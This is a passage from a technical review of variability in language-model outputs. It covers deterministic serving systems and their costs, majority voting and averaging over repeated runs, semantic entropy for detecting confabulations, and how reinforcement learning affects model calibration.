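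*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) isolated the effect of server load by sending 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems to the same SGLang server eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. With Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Accuracy stayed at about 94% for Qwen and 95% for Llama, because nearly as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

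These results differ largely because the tasks differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* found similar amounts of numerical variation in all the models it examined, and attributed the differences in their benchmark results to the models' probabilities and answer lengths. A long chain of thought is more likely to contain a near-tie, and a changed step is more likely to lead to a different answer when the problem is hard. The 2.5% figure is probably a better guide for short, easy questions, and the AIME result for long, difficult ones.

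### What the fix costs

SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, build their deterministic modes on the lab's batch-invariant kernels. During 2026, four research groups tried to make reproducibility more reliable or reduce the compute it needs.

LLM-42, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, generates text with the server's fast standard kernels and then checks it. The checker processes a fixed number of tokens at a time, so it always adds numbers in the same order. If a token doesn't match the checker's result, the server goes back to the last match and continues from there. Checking is fast because the model can process many known tokens in parallel, but it has to generate new ones one at a time. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

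Only requests that need determinism go through this check, whereas in SGLang's deterministic mode one such request slows down all the others. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests in that mode, the server's total output was 931 tokens per second if none needed determinism and about 415 if one did.

CoRun, from Nanjing University, Tencent and Peking University, keeps the standard kernels but always gives them a batch of the same size. Most standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, provided the batch size is fixed. The server reads each prompt separately, then generates text in batches of 256 requests, filling empty places with dummy entries. Zhao and colleagues measured 15% to 324% more output per second than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The method suits large jobs that keep the batch full. With only one active request, it was slower than vLLM's mode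 when the fixed batch size exceeded 64.

Detent lets the server use several fast kernels but stops it from choosing among them according to the batch. A program finds the settings through which batch size affects the choice and, before the server starts, fixes them at values tuned for the expected kind of traffic. In the worst case Xin and colleagues tested, values tuned for one kind of traffic made another kind take about four times as long.

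The table gives times relative to the standard mode of the same software on the same hardware. Figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| System and test | New system | Existing deterministic modes |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-42: median response time, Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU, 2% of requests deterministic | 1.03 | 2.16 |
| CoRun: one generation step for 32 requests | 1.68 | 4.56 |
| Detent: median response time, Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU | 1.04–1.05 | 1.39–1.49 |
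| Detent: time per token, two larger models on four GPUs | 1.04–1.17 | 1.67–10.3 |

The first and third rows both cover SGLang running the same model, but its deterministic mode appears to slow the model down much less in the later test. Xin and colleagues used a different variant of Nvidia's H100 GPU and a newer version of SGLang, whose deterministic mode was 1.76 times as fast as the older version's in one of their checks.

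Detent's developers also compared it with LLM-42, running both on the same GPU and version of SGLang. LLM-42's median response time was 15% to 20% longer than Detent's when 2% of requests needed determinism, and four to five times as long when all of them did. For large jobs with long documents, LLM-42 processed slightly more text per second than Detent when at most 20% of requests needed determinism. The comparison was not independent, but the developers' copy of LLM-42 was within 1.1% of the official version in the response-time tests. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 could come close to CoRun's output per second, and occasionally exceed it, when few requests needed determinism.

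Atil and colleagues expected the problem to persist because using hardware efficiently seemed to require mixing users' requests. The Detent results suggest that servers can mix requests and still give reproducible output, with a modest increase in time.

### Whether deterministic modes are deterministic

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the existing modes more strictly. They required every bit of every next-token score to match. Besides varying the batch, they split the prompt into different pieces, reused stored parts of earlier prompts, and compared the scores for a token during generation with those produced when the model read the same text as a prompt.

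They tested vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes, each with two attention kernels. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed every test. The fourth, SGLang with a kernel written in Triton, passed when the batch changed, but its results matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating and reading. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations produced mismatches in every kind of test. Even when only the batch changed, results matched in just 65% to 86% of comparisons.

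A one-bit mismatch usually wouldn't change the text, and Qin and colleagues note that it isn't necessarily a bug. Xin and colleagues found no mismatches in either program's deterministic mode with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B at a temperature of 0. But with random sampling, SGLang's mode failed in all 20 tests in which one neighbouring request used a temperature of 0 or top-p sampling. Teams that rely on a deterministic mode should therefore test it with their own model and settings.

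The Duke University group's own serving program, Vosti, comes with a mathematical proof that it is deterministic. The researchers call a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting sampler state always get the same scores and tokens at every position that both reach. They proved separately that the scheduling software supplies the same inputs and that the kernels do the same arithmetic in the same order. Vosti also passed all 5,488 of the group's comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models.

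On one H200 GPU, it generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or either program's standard mode. It currently runs on a single GPU, and the proof assumes that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly.

### What determinism is good for

If outputs are deterministic, auditors can check whether a particular model produced a text by rerunning the request with the same model, software and hardware and comparing the results bit for bit. A saved copy proves what the text was, but not which model produced it. Developers can also reproduce errors that appear only in certain batches, and a changed test result points to a change in their system rather than to server load.

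Removing the variation can also benefit training. In reinforcement learning, one program typically generates answers and another recalculates their token probabilities to update the model. If the two programs round differently, the updates are based on slightly wrong probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems and saw its reward collapse partway through. When the lab made the two programs compute exactly the same probabilities, training remained stable.

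Xin and colleagues had a similar result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a training recipe already known to collapse. The average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 with the standard software but reached 0.84 with Detent. In the lab's experiment, though, a standard statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse, so exact agreement isn't the only solution.

### What determinism doesn't provide

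A deterministic system repeats one draw, whether it is right or wrong. If a model gives "rise" a probability of 60% and the first draw is "fall", the same seed will return "fall" every time. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always scores zero would satisfy their definition perfectly. In tests by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode was no more accurate than its standard mode. Users who want to see the range of answers, for instance to estimate uncertainty, have to vary the seed.

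The guarantee also covers only one setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the GPU type, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs that share the model. Detent's outputs can change when its operators retune it for different traffic. The guarantee does not extend to a new version of the model, because its scores differ from the old version's by much more than rounding error.

Higher precision helps more when the hardware changes. Yuan and colleagues repeated their 12 settings with 32-bit arithmetic, and only 2.2% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH500 differed in any way, compared with over 90% in BF16. Using 32 bits throughout roughly doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

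Averaging over many answers may be enough to stabilize a benchmark score. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem at a temperature of 0.7, the small reasoning model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across six BF16 setups. Individual answers still varied, so averaging wouldn't help someone who needs to reproduce a particular report.

### What commercial services promise

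None of the main commercial services guarantees identical output in its documentation. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide says users can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs if they fix the seed and all other settings. It also describes a system fingerprint, a code that comes with each reply and changes when OpenAI alters its systems. But OpenAI has deprecated the seed setting. It recommends its newer Responses interface for new projects, and a user on its developer forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that this interface has no seed setting.

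Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure service, warns that replies can vary even if the seed and fingerprint match. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page describes its seed as a "best effort" and says deterministic output isn't guaranteed. Anthropic's *Class* reference for Ruby programmers lists no seed among the request settings. Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models.

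To get exactly the same output each time, users currently have to run an open model themselves in a deterministic mode they have tested, and keep the software version, GPU type and number of GPUs unchanged. Running the model themselves also protects them from updates by the provider. OpenAI's "chat-latest" name, for example, points to the newest model in ChatGPT for paying users. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company changed the model behind this name on November 24, 2026 and will keep updating it regularly.

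The changelog makes that update public, but a user who sees only the replies could easily miss it. A single different reply could result from a new model or from a busier server. Telling these two causes apart requires comparing many replies to the same prompts from before and after the suspected change.

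## The view that variation between runs is information to be used

A deterministic system gives the user one draw from the model's distribution of possible answers. Some researchers instead ask the model the same question many times and let the answers vary. They either combine the answers into one that is right more often than the answer from a single run, or treat disagreement among the answers as a warning that the model may be wrong.

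### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced a method called self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The model answers a question several times at a temperature above 0, writing a chain of thought each time. Software then selects the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

One test question described a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asked for the distance between the stops. When PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, always chose the most likely next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracting 20.

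The method works if correct solutions agree with each other more often than mistakes do. The right answer can then win with fewer than half of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right in 30% of runs. If its mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong numbers, each gets about 7% of the votes.

With 40 runs per question, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the average token probability of its text. This gave 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than counting votes equally, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. The share of runs that agreed was more informative, since larger majorities were right more often. Nakkiran and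 colleagues' theory of calibration over meanings offers one explanation for why agreement would predict accuracy.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number of runs $k$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

If $p$ is 60%, five runs have a 34.6% chance of giving exactly three right answers, a 25.9% chance of giving four and a 7.8% chance of giving five. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time. If $p$ is 40%, the majority is right 32% of the time.

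| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 90% on half the questions, 45% on the rest (average 67.5%) | 70% | 65% |

Voting makes the model's more likely answer win more reliably, whether or not that answer is right. Liu (2026) shows in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that accuracy over a mixed set of questions can therefore rise and then fall as the number of runs grows. In the last row of the table, five runs help because accuracy on the easy questions quickly approaches 100%. After that, it can barely rise further, while accuracy on the hard questions keeps falling. Overall accuracy eventually approaches 50%. Liu cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell in this way.

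A developer who tests only three or five runs per question can't safely assume that a majority vote over more runs will be more accurate. Liu proves that $k$ graded runs per question are enough to estimate the accuracy of majority votes over up to $k$ runs, but in general not over more than $k$, however many questions the test contains.

### Averages of numerical answers

For numerical forecasts, the equivalent of voting is to take the average. Suppose a model's forecasts of a company's operating margin are 4 points too high on average, and individual runs scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average of $k$ independent runs has a mean squared error of

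$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{k}$$

The mean squared error is 16 + 36 = 52 for one run and 16 + 4 = 20 for the average of nine. Its square root, the typical error, falls from 7.2 points to 4.5. Averaging more runs can't reduce the typical error below 4 points, because every run shares the 4-point bias.

The value of averaging therefore depends on how much of the error is shared. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this on 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and measured errors in powers of ten. Their formula splits the bias into two parts:

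$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{\mu^2}_{\text{overall bias}} + \underbrace{A}_{\text{errors specific to each question}} + \frac{B}{k}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average error over all questions, $A$ is the variance across questions of its average error on each one, and $B$ is the variance between runs on the same question. A model that is 4 points too high for one company and 4 points too low for another has no overall bias, but averaging runs doesn't correct either forecast.

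In the median model, $A$ made up 91% of the combined variance $A + B$. Averaging 30 runs reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with 74% to 79% if the runs had been unbiased on each question. Apart from their shared error, the runs were independent, so correlated random errors don't explain the poor result. Raising the temperature made almost no difference, because it increases the variation between runs, which averaging removes, but leaves the shared error in place.

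Letting the runs see each other's answers didn't help either. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread within a group by 93% but left the question-specific error unchanged. If copies of a model agree after discussion, that is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

Combining different models can help if they make different mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with groups made up of a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions, where models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best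 single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

### Tests on newer models

Stronger models leave less room for improvement on the kinds of questions that Wang and colleagues used. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 98% of problems with one run and 99.6% with 15. The extra runs removed four-fifths of the errors, but that amounts to eight problems in every 500, and token use rose about 15-fold. The smaller Flash-Lite model gained 0.4 percentage points from 20 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Loo used a second model to choose the most consistent answer rather than counting votes, so that model's choices may partly explain the small declines at high numbers of runs.

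Voting can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote among five sampled runs with a single run at a temperature of 0, using two small models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. Across eight combinations of model version and mathematics test, voting corrected a wrong answer on 4% to 12.5% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. Overall, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven combinations and fell by 3 points in the eighth. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. A win with so few votes is therefore a reason to distrust the result, or to keep the answer from the single run.

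### The peer-review study

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, tested repeated runs on tasks that require judgement. They gave eight models the abstracts of biomedical papers. One task was to decide whether experts had recommended the paper, and the other was to predict whether an expert had rated a recommended paper "Good", "Very Good" or "Exceptional". The researchers used four kinds of prompt, for a total of 32 configurations per task, and ran each configuration ten times on 100 papers.

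| | Recommendation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement between runs (kappa) | 0.885 | 0.760 |
| Vote more accurate than one run | 6 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| Vote equally accurate | 16 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Vote less accurate | 10 of 32 | 9 of 32 |

The mean gain from voting was less than 0.3 percentage points in both tasks. Many of the differences were a single percentage point, or one paper out of 100. Wu and colleagues used single runs for the rest of their study.

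The high agreement didn't mean that the models were accurate. With two of the prompts, Llama 3.3 70B gave every paper the same rating in all ten runs but matched the experts on only 31% and 28% of papers. Choosing among the three ratings at random would match about a third. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also repeated its ratings perfectly with all four prompts, and matched the experts on 37% or 38% of papers. Because these ratings never varied between runs, taking a vote across runs would not have improved them.

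The largest gains from voting came where runs agreed less. With one prompt, DeepSeek V3.1's ratings had a kappa of only 0.29, and voting raised its accuracy from 36% to 44%. But with another prompt its kappa was 0.26 and voting did not change its accuracy, so disagreement between runs allows a gain but does not guarantee one.

Wu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to reduce variation, so their result is good evidence that repeating runs in such a setup adds little. It is weaker evidence about self-consistency, which deliberately samples different lines of reasoning.

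### Semantic entropy

Repeated answers can also show which questions a model is unsure about, even if combining them doesn't improve the answer. The best-known method of this kind comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It is meant to detect confabulations, the paper's term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

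The method begins by sampling ten answers from one model at a temperature of 1, changing only the seed. A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. In reply to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

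Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. The standard version estimates these shares from the answers' token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting the answers in each group worked about as well. Users can therefore apply the method to services that hide token probabilities.

Suppose seven of ten answers mean that a company's margin will rise, two that it will fall and one that it will stay flat. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80.

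| Split of ten answers | Agreement confidence | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |
| Ten different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

Agreement confidence depends only on the size of the largest group of answers, while entropy also rises as the other answers become more varied. Entropy isn't a probability of being right, so a user needs questions with known answers to decide what level is too high.

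Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy, which is calculated after grouping answers by meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated without this grouping scored 0.69. The model's estimate of the probability that its answer was true, given its other attempts, scored 0.70.

The grouping step can fail. In one example, some answers gave only the year a television service started and others gave the full date. The answers were all compatible, but the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

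Long texts need an extra step because two biographies may cover different facts without contradicting each other. The researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 separate claims and had a model write questions for each claim that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. A claim was more likely to be false if the entropy of the answers, averaged over its questions, was high.

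Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats on every run, as Sebastian Farquhar said in a University of Oxford news release (2024). *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the problem on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average than right ones, but the AUROC was only 0.58. *BEACON* (2026) found a similarly weak 0.60 on its own set of questions. That paper promotes a rival detector, which scored 0.82 in its best run but includes semantic entropy among its 31 inputs.

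Combining agreement between runs with the model's stated confidence may be more efficient than drawing many runs. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. With a moderate number of runs, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did. Combining the two over only two runs improved AUROC by up to 12 points on average and beat either measure alone, even when that measure used many more runs. The benefit was greatest in mathematics and smaller in science and the humanities.

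### When repeated runs are worth their cost

The compute needed grows in proportion to the number of runs, but each additional run helps less. In the earlier example with a bias of 4 points, using nine runs instead of one reduces the mean squared error from 52 to 20. Another 27 runs would reduce it only to 17. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten runs, which gave most of the gain in their tests.

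A cheaper approach is to repeat only the questions that seem uncertain. Yang and colleagues run the model once and hold a vote only if signals such as its token probabilities suggest that this might help. If a vote uses $N$ runs, including the initial one, and a fraction $q$ of questions need it, the average cost per question is

$$C = 1 + (N-1)q$$

If 30% of questions get a five-run vote and the rest get a single run, the average is 2.2 runs per question instead of 5. In tests, this kind of selection cut computation by 36% to 79% and kept about 98% of the accuracy of voting on every question, although the accuracy estimate is imprecise. *Best-of-∞* (2025) instead stops sampling early on easy questions, which reduced computation by a factor of two to five.

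A small trial can show whether repetition is worthwhile for a particular task. A user could take 50 questions with known answers and run each one five times. If the runs nearly always agree, a single run is enough. If they disagree, the user can check whether the majority is right more often than a single run. The known answers are essential because repeated runs show how much the outputs vary but can't reveal an error they all share. Similarly, averaging ten scores that a model gives a stock makes the result steadier, but only later returns can show whether the average predicted them well.

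Repeated runs can also be useful without improving any answer. An analyst who has 100 forecasts but time to check only 20 could start with those with the highest semantic entropy. This works best if the forecasts contain many arbitrary errors and few consistent ones.

### Reproducible samples

Some users need output that others can reproduce, but fixing the output hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. If the model gives "rise" a probability of 60%, a reader who always gets "rise" can't tell that the model gave other answers a combined probability of 40%.

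A fixed list of seeds can preserve the spread of answers and make it reproducible. The user chooses ten seeds, such as 1 to 10, and runs the question once with each on a deterministic server at a temperature of 1. Anyone who repeats this with the same model, software and hardware will get the same ten answers, and so the same split of 7, 2 and 1. The user should choose the seeds before seeing any answers. Otherwise, they could easily keep trying seeds until one produced the answer they wanted, then present that answer as reproducible.

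The main commercial services don't guarantee identical output, but their users can save every answer and report the split. Someone who repeats the exercise should expect roughly the same split. If the true share of "rise" is 70%, the standard error with ten runs is about 14 percentage points, so six or eight answers of "rise" in the second set wouldn't be surprising.

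## Whether reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning destroy calibration

The calibration of base models matters in practice only if it survives post-training. Some researchers think it doesn't, and that rewarding correct answers inevitably makes models overconfident. Others have found useful confidence signals after reinforcement learning, though not always in the same place as before, and some have trained models to report calibrated confidence. The two sides disagree largely because they often measure different kinds of confidence.

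### What a reward for correctness leaves out

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this training, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

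A lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. Any confidence the model states doesn't affect the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to report its confidence accurately.

This reward also favours extreme token probabilities. Suppose that margins rise in 60% of a set of cases that the model can't tell apart, and fall in the rest. If the model answers "rise" with probability $q$, its expected reward is

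$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Log loss would be lowest at $q = 0.6$. A model that always answers "rise" is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for one that answers "rise" in 60% of runs. Reinforcement learning therefore improves accuracy here by removing the spread of answers that showed the uncertainty.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They show that a model can earn the maximum expected reward by giving all its probability to one correct text, and conclude that overconfidence is a structural result of this kind of training. Their proof shows only that the reward permits a collapse onto one text, not that it requires one. If several texts reach the right answer, any mixture of them earns the same maximum. Certainty is also harmless on questions the model always gets right, but becomes a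 problem when it carries over to new questions. Ma and colleagues argue that it will, because a small change to a question can change the right answer while barely affecting the model's probabilities.

### Overconfidence during training

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, in its non-thinking mode, with GRPO on mathematics problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, sampling eight answers to each problem. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

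They measured the damage with positive calibration error, which is expected calibration error restricted to groups of answers whose average confidence exceeds their accuracy:

$$\text{PCE} = \sum_{b:\,\bar{c}_b > \bar{y}_b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\bar{c}_b - \bar{y}_b)$$

In the earlier example of 100 answers, accuracy was 75% at a confidence of 0.9 and 65% at 0.6. Only the first group, with 60 answers, counts toward the positive calibration error, because only there does confidence exceed accuracy. The positive calibration error is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, compared with a calibration error of 0.11.

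Positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This five-point increase was smaller than the roughly ten-point rise in confidence, presumably because accuracy also improved. The test covered one model and 30 problems, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The average confidence of 0.88 is presumably either stated confidence or the probability of a short final answer, since the probability of a whole written solution would be close to zero.

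The ordinary calibration error can hide this kind of damage. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. Reinforcement learning for correctness alone raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.37. A model that is right on 63% of questions and always reports 100% confidence would have the same calibration error. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

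On six other sets of questions, the model trained with plain reinforcement learning was about as accurate as the base model, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.46 compared with 0.40. Its accuracy was 53.9%, so always reporting 100% confidence would again have produced the same error. After plain reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

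### Useful signals after training

The same model's token probabilities were more informative. The average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, although the calibration error was still 0.36. The probabilities were far too high overall but tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals before, during and after reasoning. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. One version learned from a stronger model's correct solutions, and another from rewards for correct answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token.

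Their confidence score measures how concentrated the probabilities are on a few tokens:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \ln p(v)$$

With two tokens, an even split gives a score of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 2.31, because the second token's 1% probability has a large negative logarithm. The score can rank answers, but it has no calibration error because it isn't a probability.

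Before the model reasoned, the researchers used the score to predict whether a majority vote would solve the problem. After the model reasoned, they used it to choose which answers to count in the vote. The table gives averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all answers vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
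| Stronger model's solutions | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the reinforcement-learning version was usually more confident about problems it would fail to solve than about problems it would solve. Its confidence still carried information, since its AUROC of 0.32 becomes 0.68 if the ranking is reversed. After reasoning, its confidence was useful, while in the other two trained versions, filtering by confidence lowered accuracy.

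The researchers stopped a solution partway through if the model's confidence fell below a threshold. On AIME 2024, this raised the accuracy of the version trained on the stronger model's solutions from 18.8% to 26.9% while using only 30% of the tokens. The reinforcement-learning version improved from 21.6% to 25.1% with half the tokens, but only to 22.9% with 30%. Its confidence became informative only after it had settled on an approach, so stopping early could discard good solutions.

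This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change where confidence is useful, but the size of the gain is less certain. Much of the improvement in voting came from AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition on which accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. Accuracy did not improve on AMC 2023, another competition.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. When they asked for a single answer letter, instruction tuning made calibration worse in most model families, though not in Mistral's, because the tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter.

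Calibration differed among reasoning models from different companies. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities became extreme. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned at length about several options, and their calibration was often at least as good as the base models'. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they couldn't test it.

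For long answers, one study compared four measures of confidence, which were the confidence a model stated, the probability it gave to its answer being true, a measure built from token probabilities, and agreement between ten runs. Only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values and had no relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models. Stated confidence was slightly better in reasoning models, particularly gpt-oss, even though that family's token probabilities had become extreme.

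*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that reasoning can improve the calibration of stated confidence. It compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right on 71.8% of questions, with a calibration error of 0.129. A reasoning model built on the same base was right on 72.7%, with an error of 0.042. The gain in accuracy is too small to explain the drop in calibration error. The published results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in every column. This is probably a copying error, so the count of 33 may be less reliable.

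Yoon and colleagues interrupted models' reasoning at different points and asked for an answer, to see when confidence became more accurate. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they continued, while ordinary models did not improve significantly. Removing passages in which a model explored alternatives or corrected itself made calibration worse. Adding examples of such reasoning to the prompt improved the calibration of ordinary models.

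### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement between direct answers and found that base models were calibrated. They found miscalibration in Mistral's preference-trained version and with chain of thought. In the HotpotQA experiment, however, the base model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, so reinforcement learning had little calibration of that kind to destroy. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models that were often very overconfident. Their result shows that reasoning can improve calibration relative to those models, but it does not show that reasoning restores the calibration of base models.

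Ma and colleagues observed a rise in overconfidence, while Li and colleagues found a useful signal after reasoning. These findings are also compatible, since confidence can be far too high and still rank answers well. A developer could use such a signal to choose among 100 solutions, but it would mislead someone reading only one.

The results on agreement are harder to reconcile. Nakkiran and colleagues found that chain of thought could make agreement either too low or too high in instruction-tuned models, while Müller and colleagues found it well calibrated in long reasoning. One of Müller and colleagues' main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. This correlation would be perfect in a model whose accuracy was always ten points above its confidence, so a high value doesn't rule out the errors Nakkiran and colleagues found. Müller and colleagues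 also had the models judge each option of a multiple-choice question separately. A model that rejected all four options every time would have perfect agreement and be right on 75% of its judgements, so these figures may not carry over to open-ended questions.

The results on stated confidence may differ because of the prompts. Yoon and colleagues told models to reason about their confidence before choosing from ten described levels, such as "almost certain", while Müller and colleagues asked for a probability after the model had finished its answer.

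Overall, the evidence supports the claim that rewarding only correctness makes stated confidence and token probabilities too high, but not the stronger claim that it always destroys the information in them. Agreement seems to survive best in science and mathematics.

### A reward for accurate confidence

If a reward for correctness gives no reason to report doubt, one remedy is to add a term that does. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence $q$. Its reward is the usual 1 or 0 minus the squared error of the confidence, as in the Brier score:

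$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average of $y$ is $p$, and the average squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as derived earlier. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

Only the middle term depends on $q$, and it is zero at $q = p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

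| Stated confidence, if the chance of being right is 70% | Reward for correctness alone | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
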